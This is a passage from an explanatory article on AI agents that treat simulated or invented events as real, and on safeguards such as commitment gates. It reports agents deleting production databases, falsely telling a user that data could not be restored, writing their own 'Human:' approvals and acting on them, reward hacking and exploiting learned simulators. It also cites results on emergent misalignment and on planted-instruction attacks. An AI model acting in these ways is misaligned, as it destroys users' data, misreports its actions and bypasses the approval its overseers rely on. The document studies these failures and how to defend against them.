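One part of the episode does fit the pattern of an invented state. The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he could not restore it, but he recovered the data. The agent had stated as fact something it had not observed, and SaaStr writes that this nearly prevented the recovery.

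Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and announced a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes without risking live code. If such a mode takes away the model's tools, it works better than an instruction not to act, because the program has nothing to execute even when the model describes a change. The mode protects users only while it is switched on, and SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a code freeze.

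Some deletions involve no simulation, even when people describe them as confusion about what is real. Fortune (2026) reports that a developer named Grigorev made a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, which gave his automation false information about what was "real" and what was safe to delete. It erased his live production system instead of cleaning up duplicates. Grigorev wrote that he had removed safety checks by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

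### An approval that nobody gave

In other cases, the agent writes the user's part of the conversation and then acts on it. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer describes asking Anthropic's coding agent to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. The agent found five real typos. It then wrote a message saying that they were all intentional, followed by "Please deploy", and published the draft. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied that he had written the message.

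Edward James Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, reports similar behaviour in Claude Code while it monitored training runs unattended. Between checks, the agent sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then followed it. In one example, it had asked whether to save a set of changes and received no reply. After an automatic notice that another task had finished, the agent wrote an approval itself and began to act on it. When Young interrupted to say he had not typed the message, the agent replied that it would disregard it and had not changed anything.

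A plausible explanation for these cases is that language models learn to continue text, and the most natural continuation of a request for permission is often a reply. Usually the program stops the model after the request and waits for a person to answer. If the model keeps writing, it can supply the reply itself, and that reply becomes part of the text from which it chooses its next action. The reply then has the same effect as one from a real user, unless the model keeps track of who wrote it.

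Faults in the surrounding program can look much the same from the outside. In a May 2026 post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user reports that the agent offered several options and then acted on a message choosing option B, which the user had not sent. The message included a date, a time and the tags that the program uses for a user's words. The model could have copied that format from earlier messages, or the program could have inserted the message. *Who Said What to Whom* describes an agent that asked whether to commit some changes and, when the developer asked which changes, began committing them. The article blames a design in which several agents share one session and nothing records which of them wrote what. That would be a fault in the program, although part of the evidence for it is Claude's own explanation.

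Dwyer (2026) argues in *Claude mixes up who said what* that this bug is different in kind from both hallucination and missing permission limits. He has a point about permissions. A user may reasonably allow an agent to publish articles on request, but requiring a request gives no protection if the agent can invent one. The distinction from hallucination is less clear, since the agent has still invented an event. A more useful difference is that the program running the agent can often check whether the user gave approval without relying on the model's account, because it normally has its own record of what the user typed. In tests, GPT-6 Astra made a related mistake by treating automated messages as permission. The check would catch that mistake only if the record also showed which senders could give permission.

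Young worries that a model could come to use invented approvals to cheat while appearing to follow instructions, for example by imagining a user who says it may skip a test. None of his examples shows this happening. We also can't estimate from user reports how common any of these failures are, because people rarely post about sessions where nothing went wrong. A benchmark could measure invented tool results and approvals fairly easily by comparing what the agent claims to have received with the program's log of what the agent was sent.

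### Swapping the reasoning between two histories

User reports rarely establish why an agent acted, because nobody reruns the session with one thing changed. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran such comparisons in a small artificial file system. It contains three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to an archive without touching a locked file. It sees each file's status at the start. From time to time, a background process switches one of the locks and announces which file it changed but not the new status, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

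The researchers tested two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either write reasoning before each command or answer directly. For the main experiment, they made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked. The file's status never changed afterwards. Each model wrote its reasoning for both versions, and the researchers then put the reasoning from one version into the other. The table shows the number of pairs in which the model moved the file.

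| Actual status of the file | Reasoning supplied | Qwen3-8B, of 114 pairs | Qwen3.5-9B, of 104 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | None | 18 | 31 |
| Unlocked | Written for this history | 45 | 41 |
| Locked | None | 4 | 9 |
| Locked | Written for this history | 0 | 0 |
| Locked | Written for the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |

Neither model moved the locked file when it used its own reasoning. Both models moved it about as often as if it really had been unlocked when they were given reasoning from a history in which it was unlocked, even though the correct status was still in their context. When the reasoning stayed the same and only the history changed, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

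A harder version of the task added one announced switch of the lock, so the file's current status was the opposite of its starting one. Qwen3-8B again followed the reasoning. Across 122 pairs, it moved the locked file 4 times with its own reasoning and 39 times with reasoning from the other version. The swap affected Qwen3.5-9B much less, with 7 moves of the locked file under its own reasoning and 12 under the swapped reasoning across 303 pairs. The dependence on reasoning is therefore strong in the simpler task, but in the harder one it varies between two models from the same developer.

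The swapped reasoning describes a world that differs from the real one in a single fact. If none of it belongs in the permitted summary, the leak for Qwen3-8B in the simpler task is 43 of 114, or 38 percentage points. The researchers placed this reasoning where the model's own conclusions normally go and did not label it as hypothetical. The figure therefore shows what can happen when a supposition has lost its label, not how often agents mistake their own suppositions for facts. To find out how well a label works, a tester could repeat the swap with the same reasoning under the heading "Suppose the file were unlocked".

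### Why the same dependence helps and harms

An agent that ignored its own reasoning would be immune to the swap, but it would also lose the benefit of reasoning. In full runs of the task, Qwen3-8B broke the lock rule in 1.4% to 2.3% of its attempts to move or delete a file in the log folder when it reasoned, and in 22.8% when it answered directly. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 3.4% to 4.8% with reasoning and 15.2% without.

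The content of the reasoning produced this improvement. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 fixed histories for each model and replaced the reasoning with other text. A row of dots of the same length hardly changed the rate of violations. Reasoning from an unrelated history didn't help either, and for Qwen3-8B the violation rate was higher than with no reasoning. The model's conclusions about the current situation carry over to its action, so a model that can use correct conclusions can also be misled by false ones. If the cloud agent's reasoning shifts from "if nothing depends on this database" to "since nothing depends on this database", the agent may go ahead with the deletion as readily as if it had checked.

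Small corrections to the reasoning may not prevent this. When the researchers edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The model's decision seems to depend more on the plan its reasoning reaches than on the individual facts in it. For the cloud agent, adding "the database is still in use" to a long argument for deleting it might therefore have little effect unless the agent works through the argument again.

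An accurate summary of the facts was not enough either. The researchers replaced each model's own reasoning with a correct table of every file's status and location just before it acted. With the table, Qwen3-8B's violation rate fell from 49% to 32% of attempts, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. The total number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model tried to move many more files. A permitted channel that carries only a short report of lost bookings and downtime may keep unwanted content out, but the agent may still need to reason afresh about what the report means for its current choice.

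Notes from earlier steps can also mislead an agent. In 75 cases for each model, an earlier note correctly said that a file was unlocked, and then an announced switch locked it. When Qwen3-8B did not reason before acting, it moved the locked file in 31 cases with its notes in the text and in 10 without them. With the notes present, it still moved the file in 21 cases when it reasoned afresh before acting. These notes were outdated rather than hypothetical, but a plan's expected result could mislead an agent in the same way if it were recorded in the notes as something that had already happened.

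A provenance tag in the text helps only to the extent that the model uses it. The researchers numbered the announcements and told the model that each was a separate event. In a new run, this cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe moves from 26 to 13 of 75 when it reasoned before acting. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning and changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.

All these results come from two fairly small models in a toy environment, and the swaps tested single decisions using transplanted text. Larger agents may be better at detecting when their reasoning contradicts the history.

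### Whether a model represents the difference internally

Even if the text doesn't reliably mark which statements are factual and which are fictional, a model might represent the difference internally. Researchers look for such information with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's internal activity. A probe that could distinguish a real deletion from an imagined one might alert the program before the agent acted.

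Mouseli and Moayedi probed for the status of the file locks, but a probe for fiction would have the same difficulties. For Qwen3-8B, their probes scored between 0.83 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance, on files whose last stated status was still correct, but only between 0.47 and 0.69 on files whose status had since changed. Overall they did about as well as a classifier given only the words of the prompt. A probe for fiction could also succeed by relying on word choice, because stories tend to use different words from server logs. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it on the same sentence, such as "the bookings database is gone", once as a tool result and once as a supposition.

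A successful probe would still not show that the model uses the distinction when it acts. Mouseli and Moayedi took internal activity from a run in which a file was locked and copied it into a run in which the file was unlocked, without any reasoning in between. When they asked the model whether the file was locked, its answer depended mostly on activity at the words of the question. Its command to move the file depended much more on activity from the earlier history. An agent might therefore answer correctly that a deletion was only imagined, but base its next command on other information. The more telling experiment would be to change the internal signal that separates fiction from fact and see whether the agent's actions change too.

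## How simulated experience and labelled fiction change what a system learns

Hypothetical content can also cause harm through training, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The weights contain no record of which examples were real. The risk arises when an agent practises on events it has imagined or when a model learns from text labelled as false or fictional. Researchers have studied imagined practice since 1990, while most of the experiments on labelled text described here date from 2025 and 2026.

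### Practising on a learned model

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, strengthening its preference for actions that lead to reward. Because real trials can be slow or dangerous, Richard Sutton proposed a design in 1990, called Dyna, in which the agent also practises on a model of the world that it builds from experience. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes a version named Dyna-Q. For each state x and action a, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(x, a), of how much reward it will eventually collect if it takes that action in that state, with later rewards counting for less.

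The agent repeats a short loop:

1. It decides whether the next step will be real or hypothetical.
2. It starts from its current state if the step is real, or picks any state if it is hypothetical, and chooses an action.
3. The world, or the model standing in for it, returns a reward r and a next state y.
4. If the step was real, the agent uses the result to correct its model.
5. In either case, it updates its estimate:

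Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + γe(y) − Q(x, a)]

e(y) is the highest Q-value available in the next state, γ is a discount for delay, and β sets how far each update moves the estimate. The bracketed term is the gap between the value calculated from this step and the agent's current estimate.

Only step 4 treats the two kinds of experience differently, because it updates the model from real experience alone. Without that restriction, the agent would train its model on the model's own predictions. Real and hypothetical steps update the Q-values in the same way, so nobody can tell from a finished Q-value how much of it came from hypothetical steps. De Kleer's truth maintenance system would have kept a label on every conclusion that depended on a supposition.

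Combining real and simulated experience makes learning much faster. Sutton tested a related version of Dyna-Q in a maze of 54 squares, with a reward only at the goal. Halfway through its second trip, an agent that learned only from real steps had learned just the last move before the goal, while an agent that took 100 hypothetical steps for every real one had learned much of the route. The second agent had generally found the best path by its fourth trip.

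### One wrong prediction

Suppose the cloud agent learns this way and its account is running out of storage. The example has three states: storage full, task over, and bookings restored. Archiving old records ends the task with a reward of 1. Deleting the bookings database would actually end the task with a reward of −10, but the agent has never tried it. It has deleted smaller databases that had backups, so its model predicts that deleting this one leads to the bookings-restored state, with space free.

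This database has no backup, so the third state can't occur. Its value is an arbitrary number assigned by the program, say 2. If there is no reward along the way, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.5, an imagined deletion gives a target value of 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and each update moves the estimate halfway to 1.8.

| Imagined deletions so far | Value of archiving | Value of deleting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
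| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.575 |

After two imagined deletions, the agent prefers to delete the real database. This is a simulated-as-real error but not strictly a leak, since the predicted value came through the permitted channel. A real deletion would correct the model, but only after destroying the bookings. If the model is a neural network, it may also make the same wrong prediction about the next database.

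Overly pessimistic predictions can last even longer, because the agent avoids the experience that would correct them. In another of Sutton's tests, a shortcut opened in the maze after the agents had learned a longer route. The only agent that found it received a bonus for actions it had not tried in the maze itself for a long time. This bonus is useful in a maze, but it would make deleting the bookings database more attractive the longer the agent went without doing it.

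### A policy that exploited its simulator

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of the video game Doom. The player must dodge monsters' fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Two networks learned the game from 10,000 recordings of random play. One compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and the other predicted the next frame and whether the player would die. A small controller then learned to choose the moves.

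In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that kept the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could see the simulator's internal state, which a human player never sees, and that this made the simulator's flaws easier to exploit.

They tried to prevent this by making the simulation less predictable. A setting called temperature controls how random the predicted frames are. The table gives average scores for controllers trained at each temperature.

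| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210, so they had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters failed to shoot no matter what the player did, so the high simulated score there was due more to a broken simulator than to a clever exploit. Moderate randomness helped a great deal, but simulated scores were highest where real performance was worst, so a developer needs real trials to choose the temperature.

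*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the episode, says that an agent trained in a learned world model is optimising against the quirks of a neural network. The same problem could arise if a developer trained the cloud agent using a language model that imitates a cloud provider's replies. The agent might learn which commands make the language model report success, whether or not they would work on a real account.

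### Hallucinated values and short rollouts

The wrong prediction in the three-state example did harm because the agent raised the value of a real state towards that of an imaginary one. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, call the values assigned to imaginary states hallucinated values. An agent can't learn what such a state is worth because it can't reach the state, or reaches it too rarely.

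Researchers built a grid world with a border that the agent can't enter, then gave the agent a model that wrongly predicted it could and set a high starting value for the border squares. The three Dyna methods that updated the values of real states towards those of simulated states got stuck near the border. Two methods that updated only towards the values of real states learned to reach the goal. Because the researchers put the fault in on purpose, the experiment shows that hallucinated values can ruin learning, but not how often they do.

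The researchers then tested the same three methods on three standard problems, using models learned from data. In two of the problems, all three methods did worse than an agent that did no imagined practice. In the third, balancing a pole on a cart, two of the methods did better than that agent, so imagined practice isn't always harmful, even with an imperfect model.

Aminmansour and colleagues recommend using the model to predict backwards from a state the agent has really visited. The model generates states and actions that might have led there, and the agent updates their values towards the value of the real state. When the model stayed fixed, this method did best in all three problems, though part of the gain may come from passing information about rewards back over several steps at a time. The method can't detect every false prediction. If the cloud agent's model wrongly predicted that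 deletion leads to a good state that really exists, the agent would still learn to value deletion.

A better-known remedy is to limit how far ahead the agent simulates. Small errors accumulate over a simulated sequence, or rollout, because each prediction starts from the previous one. A model that is right 98% of the time at each step has about a 90% chance of getting through five steps without an error, but only about a 36% chance of getting through fifty. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses short rollouts that branch off from real data. This method needed fewer real trials than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best methods that used no model.

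Their first theoretical analysis suggested that real data is always preferable to simulated data, even when the real data comes from an older version of the agent. They considered this too pessimistic, and used measurements of how well models generalise to justify some simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, reports that in practice simulated steps often outnumber real ones by a factor of 5 to 20 once the developer trusts the model.

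*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) points out that short rollouts still allow exploitation. They would not have helped the cloud agent in the example, because its rollout was already a single step from a real state, and the error was in that step.

### Language agents in artificial tasks

Language-model agents also learn from artificial tasks, where faulty scoring can do as much harm as faulty prediction. For example, if a coding exercise gives full marks for passing a few visible tests, an agent can pass by writing the expected answers into its code, which researchers call reward hacking.

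MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to reward hack in training resembling that of Anthropic's production models also developed emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarises their attempt to repair the models with further safety training. The misbehaviour disappeared from tests that looked like ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model had to carry out tasks as an agent.

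The agent in such training may well be right that the task is an exercise. Its actions affect no customers, but the training still changes the model that customers later use.

### Training on documents marked as false

Developers sometimes teach a model a fact or value through synthetic-document finetuning, which means generating many varied documents that take it for granted and training the model on them. Anthropic uses this method to instil desirable values, and safety researchers use it to plant false beliefs for experiments. It also makes it easy to test whether a model will still believe a claim that its training documents label as false.

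Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *Negation Neglect* with six invented claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level textbook on Python programming. For each claim, they generated documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that its content was fabricated and nobody should believe it. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open-weight model, on each claim.

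To measure belief, they asked 50 questions about each claim, including some meant to detect a model that merely repeats the claim. The belief rate is the share of answers that treat the claim as true.

| What the model received | Average belief rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claims | 2.5% |
| Training on the documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| Training on the documents with warnings | 88.6% |
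| The documents with warnings as part of the prompt, without training | 15.3% |

Training on the documents without warnings raised the model's rate of belief in their claims by about 90 percentage points, and adding warnings reduced that increase by fewer than 4 points. The model could understand the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when it read the same documents in its prompt. A developer who tested the warnings by putting the documents in the model's prompt would therefore get a misleadingly good result.

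Adding more warnings, with one before and one after every sentence that mentioned the claim, barely changed the belief rate. Adding the true story, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, lowered the rate more, but it was still 39.9%. The researchers also found the effect in every other model they tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5.

The warnings worked when they were part of the claim itself. After training on documents with sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", the belief rate was 0% for one claim and 7% for another, that an invented man named Brennan Holloway was a dentist. In open answers, the model denied that Holloway was a dentist, but it still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a blank. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict words related to dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%, which suggests that the 7% came mostly from an association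 between the name and the word.

For the cloud agent, this is a reason to record "the agent did not delete the bookings database" rather than describe the deletion in a paragraph headed "Simulation only". The heading may be clear to an agent that reads its notes, but it may have little effect on what a model learns if a developer later trains it on those notes.

### Fiction and forbidden behaviour

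Mayne and colleagues found that other labels did no more than "false" to stop models believing the claims. They marked documents as fiction, for example, or gave the claim a 3% probability of being true. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the average belief rate still rose from 12% to above 97% in all these cases.

The researchers then tested behaviour instead of factual claims. They generated conversations in which an assistant behaved badly, and began each document with a warning that a model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B-A3B misbehaved about as often after training on these documents as after training on versions without the warning. The effect was strongest on questions similar to those in the training documents. It did not appear in all the models tested, so the evidence is weaker for behaviour than for factual claims.

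The result still matters for transcripts of simulated mistakes. A company might collect transcripts in which the cloud agent deleted a database during an exercise, mark each one as an example to avoid, and add them to the training data. The evidence from Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests that this could teach the model to delete databases.

### Does ordinary training have the same effect?

Models treat Harry Potter as fictional, so something in their training must teach them to. The difference may be that the original training text contains many documents describing Harry Potter as a character in books and films, while the experimental documents mostly described the invented event and put the denial in the surrounding text. Mayne and colleagues have described an informal test, not included in the paper, that used equal numbers of documents supporting a claim and documents denying it within the sentence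 that stated it. The belief rate for the more outlandish claims was near zero by the end.

The training method could also matter. The researchers adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and trained on many documents about one claim in a short time. Changing the number of added weights made little difference within the range they tested. Nobody yet knows how strong the effect would be if the same documents were scattered through a model's original training.

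Retracted scientific papers might be an example outside the laboratory, since journals often leave the text up with a retraction notice. In rough early checks, the researchers found cases where a model repeated a retracted paper's conclusions when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model could also have learned the conclusions from copies made before the retraction.

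Models can also make the opposite mistake, treating a claim as fiction although no training document labelled it that way. One of the researchers trained Kimi K2.5 on documents about an invented earthquake that destroyed San Francisco in 2023, with no warning that it was false. When asked about the city's recent history, the model often mentioned the earthquake in its reasoning but then dismissed it as the plot of a disaster film. This may happen when a claim is extravagant enough to sound like fiction.

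### Instructions that limit the lesson

Some labels limit what a model learns. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and all in capitals, and it learned both habits. When they instead added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

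Training a model to write insecure code without telling the user can also make it express hostile views on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When each training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model showed far less of this hostility once the instruction was removed, but it still wrote insecure code. A similar instruction might keep a cloud agent from becoming generally malicious while leaving it just as ready to delete databases.

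A more specific instruction can also reduce the narrow habit. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on programming answers that passed the one visible test but failed in general, adding instructions that asked for code that works only on the given test. These models later cheated less than models trained without the instructions. With two of the four instructions, Qwen-2-7B wrote more correct programs than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat.

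The technique also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Its effect depends heavily on wording. In the flattery experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Preliminary tests by Wichers and colleagues suggest that the protection may weaken with longer training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues applied inoculation prompting during reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude.

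### Why one label works better than the other

Inoculation concerns behaviour and *Negation Neglect* concerns facts, but this does not seem to explain why their results differ. Warnings failed to contain bad behaviour in one model, and in a short experiment by Mayne and colleagues, a model trained on a false claim did not come to believe it at all. They put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and trained the model only on the reply, which was a full document. The experiment is not in their paper and deserves repeating.

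When the label is a separate instruction, its content also matters. Tan and colleagues compared an instruction mentioning errors in the model's code with a very similar one that didn't mention them, and only the first reduced misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse than instructions to cheat.

The explanation that fits most of the evidence is that a label limits what a model learns from training text when it makes that text easier to predict. Language models learn by predicting the next token. If a model gives the correct token a probability p, training pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is about ten times stronger at a probability of 1% than at 90%. An instruction to speak Spanish makes Spanish words more likely, so training on them changes the model less. Tan and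 colleagues describe this as making the trait, here speaking Spanish, less surprising.

A warning that a story is false does much less to help the model predict the story's details. The model still has to learn which singer won which race, and the simplest change that makes those words more likely in the document may also make them more likely elsewhere. When the text says the singer "did not win", the model has to predict the denial itself. A warning against bad behaviour may even be counterproductive, because it leads the model to expect good behaviour and so makes the bad example that follows more surprising.

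Tan and colleagues tested part of this explanation by teaching a model new associations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". They then used both sentences as inoculation prompts. "You are Bob" limited the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction, but "You are Alice" was less effective for capitals.

Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection during training. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions drew out any cheating, yet some still gave protection, so predictability, as they measured it, can't be the whole explanation. They suggest that this model, which had no prior training in following instructions, did not respond to the instructions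 at first.

Predictability also doesn't explain why a model doesn't learn the more careful lesson that the claim appears only in documents that call it false. Mayne and colleagues showed that a model can learn this. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on documents about an invented eruption of Vesuvius in 2015, along with 150 questions whose answers didn't support the claim. The model learned to predict the documents as well as before but still denied the eruption. When the researchers removed those answers and continued training on the documents, belief in the eruption quickly returned. They conclude that training favours representing the claim as true, but they don't know where this bias comes from.

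A direct comparison would train the same model on the same false claim and vary only whether the label predicts the claim or denies it, and whether the model also has to learn to predict the label. None of the main experiments does this, so the explanation is a good guide for choosing labels but not yet an established mechanism.

### What the instruction leaves behind

A model trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behaviour under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset in which some answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation. Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about their name. Seven of the ten models trained with it did so in at most 1% of answers when they were given no special instruction,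 but the rate was close to 100% when the researchers restored the role-play instruction.

Other instructions could also trigger the persona. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced it in up to 90% of answers in some models and never in others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered it. The models had apparently linked the persona more to the instruction's wording or subject matter than to its meaning.

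Other researchers report similar behaviour. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Riché and nielsrolf argued in 2026 that inoculation teaches a model to make its behaviour depend on whether the instruction is present. In experiments with a small Llama model and risky financial advice, Bejjani found that the most protective instructions were also the strongest triggers when he used them again. This fits the predictability explanation. If an instruction already accounts for the behaviour, training puts little pressure on the model to change elsewhere, and the model should still show the behaviour when the instruction returns.

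A model can form such a link even without an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, of which a fifth were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were harmless recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. But when one question mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. A developer who didn't know that the poisonous recipes were all for fish would have had little reason to test questions about fishing.

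Training a model on its own attempts reduces the problem somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers and another on a different model's wrong answers. When they gave the original instruction again, 11.6% of the first copy's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% of the second's. Using the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B. This may also help explain why MacDiarmid and colleagues had less success when they added a permissive instruction to finished transcripts and trained on those than when they let the model make its attempts under the instruction.

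Including the reasoning behind each answer also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time after training on the answers alone, and 3.1% after training with the reasoning included. The reasoning usually explained that the user wanted a wrong answer, so it may have worked as a more detailed label. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, and the result may differ in the training that companies use for their largest models.

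If a developer trains the cloud agent on deletions labelled as drills, the agent may delete nothing in ordinary tests. A more useful test would place it in a live account that has a few features of a drill, such as a project name containing "test" or customer records that look invented.

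## How a commitment gate works

A commitment gate is a check that a designer puts between a language model's request to act and the execution of that request. The gate releases the proposed action, holds it until a person decides, or rejects it. This check is useful because labels in a prompt or in training data don't reliably stop a model from treating a simulated deletion as a real one.

### Options, intentions and commitments

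In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions, unlike desires, involve commitment. A person choosing between a train and a flight can keep both options open. Once she intends to take the train, she normally stops weighing the two, works out how to get to the station and rules out plans that conflict with the journey.

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) states this idea in formal logic. In simplified terms, an agent has a persistent goal if it believes something is not yet true, wants it to become true, and will keep that goal until it believes the thing has happened or never can. If the goal depends on a reason, the agent can also drop it when it stops believing the reason. An agent intends an act when it has a persistent goal of having done it.

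While the cloud agent compares deleting the bookings database with archiving old records, deletion is only an option. It becomes an intention when the agent settles on it and starts preparing the command. The database is still intact, because commitment, as used here, happens only when the program executes the command. A gate acts between the intention and the execution.

Intentions are useful for planning because they persist, but they can also outlast the reasons for them. Suppose the agent decides on Monday to delete a database because nothing reads from it, and on Tuesday the billing team connects to it. If the goal depends on that reason, the agent should drop it, but it can do so only if it notices the change. Outdated notes misled the models in Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, so a gate should check directly whether the reason still holds.

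### The gate, step by step

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, describe an action as a record with six parts: the operation, its object, its content, the acting role, the tool and the time. Ordinary text often leaves some of these unspecified. "Notify the customer", for example, could mean drafting a message, sending it or asking for approval to send it.

Suppose an employee asks what would happen if the company deleted the bookings database, and the agent writes a long forecast and then requests the deletion. The procedure below adapts ideas from a paper by Armesto and Kolb and from Haryanto's *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, which includes a gate written as an algorithm. Both papers are conceptual and report no experiments.

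1. **Structured proposal.** The agent names the operation, the database's identifier, the tool and the person it is acting for. It also cites the instruction it is following and the facts it relies on.
2. **Provenance check.** The gate looks up each citation in the program's own log. The employee's message is there, but it is a question. The claim that nothing depends on the database comes from the agent's forecast, so it is simulated and not observed. The proposal fails here, but a real instruction would go on to the next steps.
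3. **Target check.** The gate establishes which database the identifier refers to and whether it is live.
4. **Authority check.** The gate confirms that this employee may order the deletion and that this agent may carry it out.
5. **Freshness check.** The gate reads the relevant facts again. If one has changed, the proposal lapses and the agent has to plan again.
6. **Decision.** The gate releases a proposal that passes every check. It holds one that needs a named person's approval and rejects one that the rules forbid.
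7. **Record.** The gate stores the proposal, its grounds, the decision and the result.

The provenance check requires a difficult judgement, because simple code can confirm that a message exists but not that it is an instruction. One solution is to require the employee to press a button for each deletion. Haryanto instead applies fixed rules first and then has a second language model check for subtler problems. The second model can block or escalate an action that the rules allow, but it can't allow one that they block.

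Checking each action separately isn't enough because, as Armesto and Kolb point out, an institution may permit two steps individually but forbid them together. For example, the cloud agent might be allowed to delete any database that has a backup, and also to delete old backups. If it deletes the database first and then the backup, it destroys the data without breaking either rule.

Armesto and Kolb also propose stricter standards for more serious actions. If R(a) is the severity of action a, the agent may act only when

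Pr(all conditions hold | history) ≥ α(R(a))

A commitment gate lets an agent act only if the estimated probability that certain conditions are met reaches a threshold, α. The conditions cover the meaning of the request, the evidence, the method and the authority to act. The threshold never falls as the severity of the action rises, so a company might require 90% confidence to rename a chart and 99.99% to delete a database. The gate depends on an accurate probability estimate, and a vivid simulation can distort that estimate if the agent runs the simulation first.

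A gate can also fail because of timing. If the billing team connects to the database between the freshness check and the deletion, the gate has relied on facts that are no longer true. Haryanto wants every check to use one consistent snapshot of the facts and lists the timing problem as unresolved. He also writes that the system records each decision before acting on it, but his algorithm logs the decision last. A crash between the deletion and the logging could leave no record of the deletion, so it is safer to record the decision first and add the result later.

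### Why the check sits outside the model's text

An instruction such as "check for permission before deleting" is part of the same text as the simulation, and the model may fail to follow it. Agents have also written their own approvals and asked for permission in the same message as the action. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) distinguishes between safeguards in a prompt, in a model's learned behaviour and in a boundary the model can't reach, of which only the boundary can still work when the model has misunderstood everything.

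Costa and colleagues used planted instructions to attack FIDES, an agent that tracks where its data came from. 21 attacks succeeded without a check before each tool call, and none succeeded with it. When they added the same kind of check to an ordinary agent, successful attacks fell from 152 to none.

A gate also needs the right information. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, write π(H) for the part of a history H that a gate can see. Suppose the gate should allow the action in history H but not in history H′. If

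π(H) = π(H′)

then the gate can't reliably decide, because the two cases look the same to it. A gate that sees only "delete the bookings database" can't tell whether the employee ordered the deletion or the agent imagined it. It therefore needs the program's log. The agent's full reasoning is riskier evidence, especially if the gate uses a language model that the same vivid simulation could sway.

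The agent must also have no way to act except through the gate. If it can find the cloud provider's password in a file, it can delete the database directly. The company should therefore give the deletion credentials only to the gate.

### Dry runs and planning-only modes

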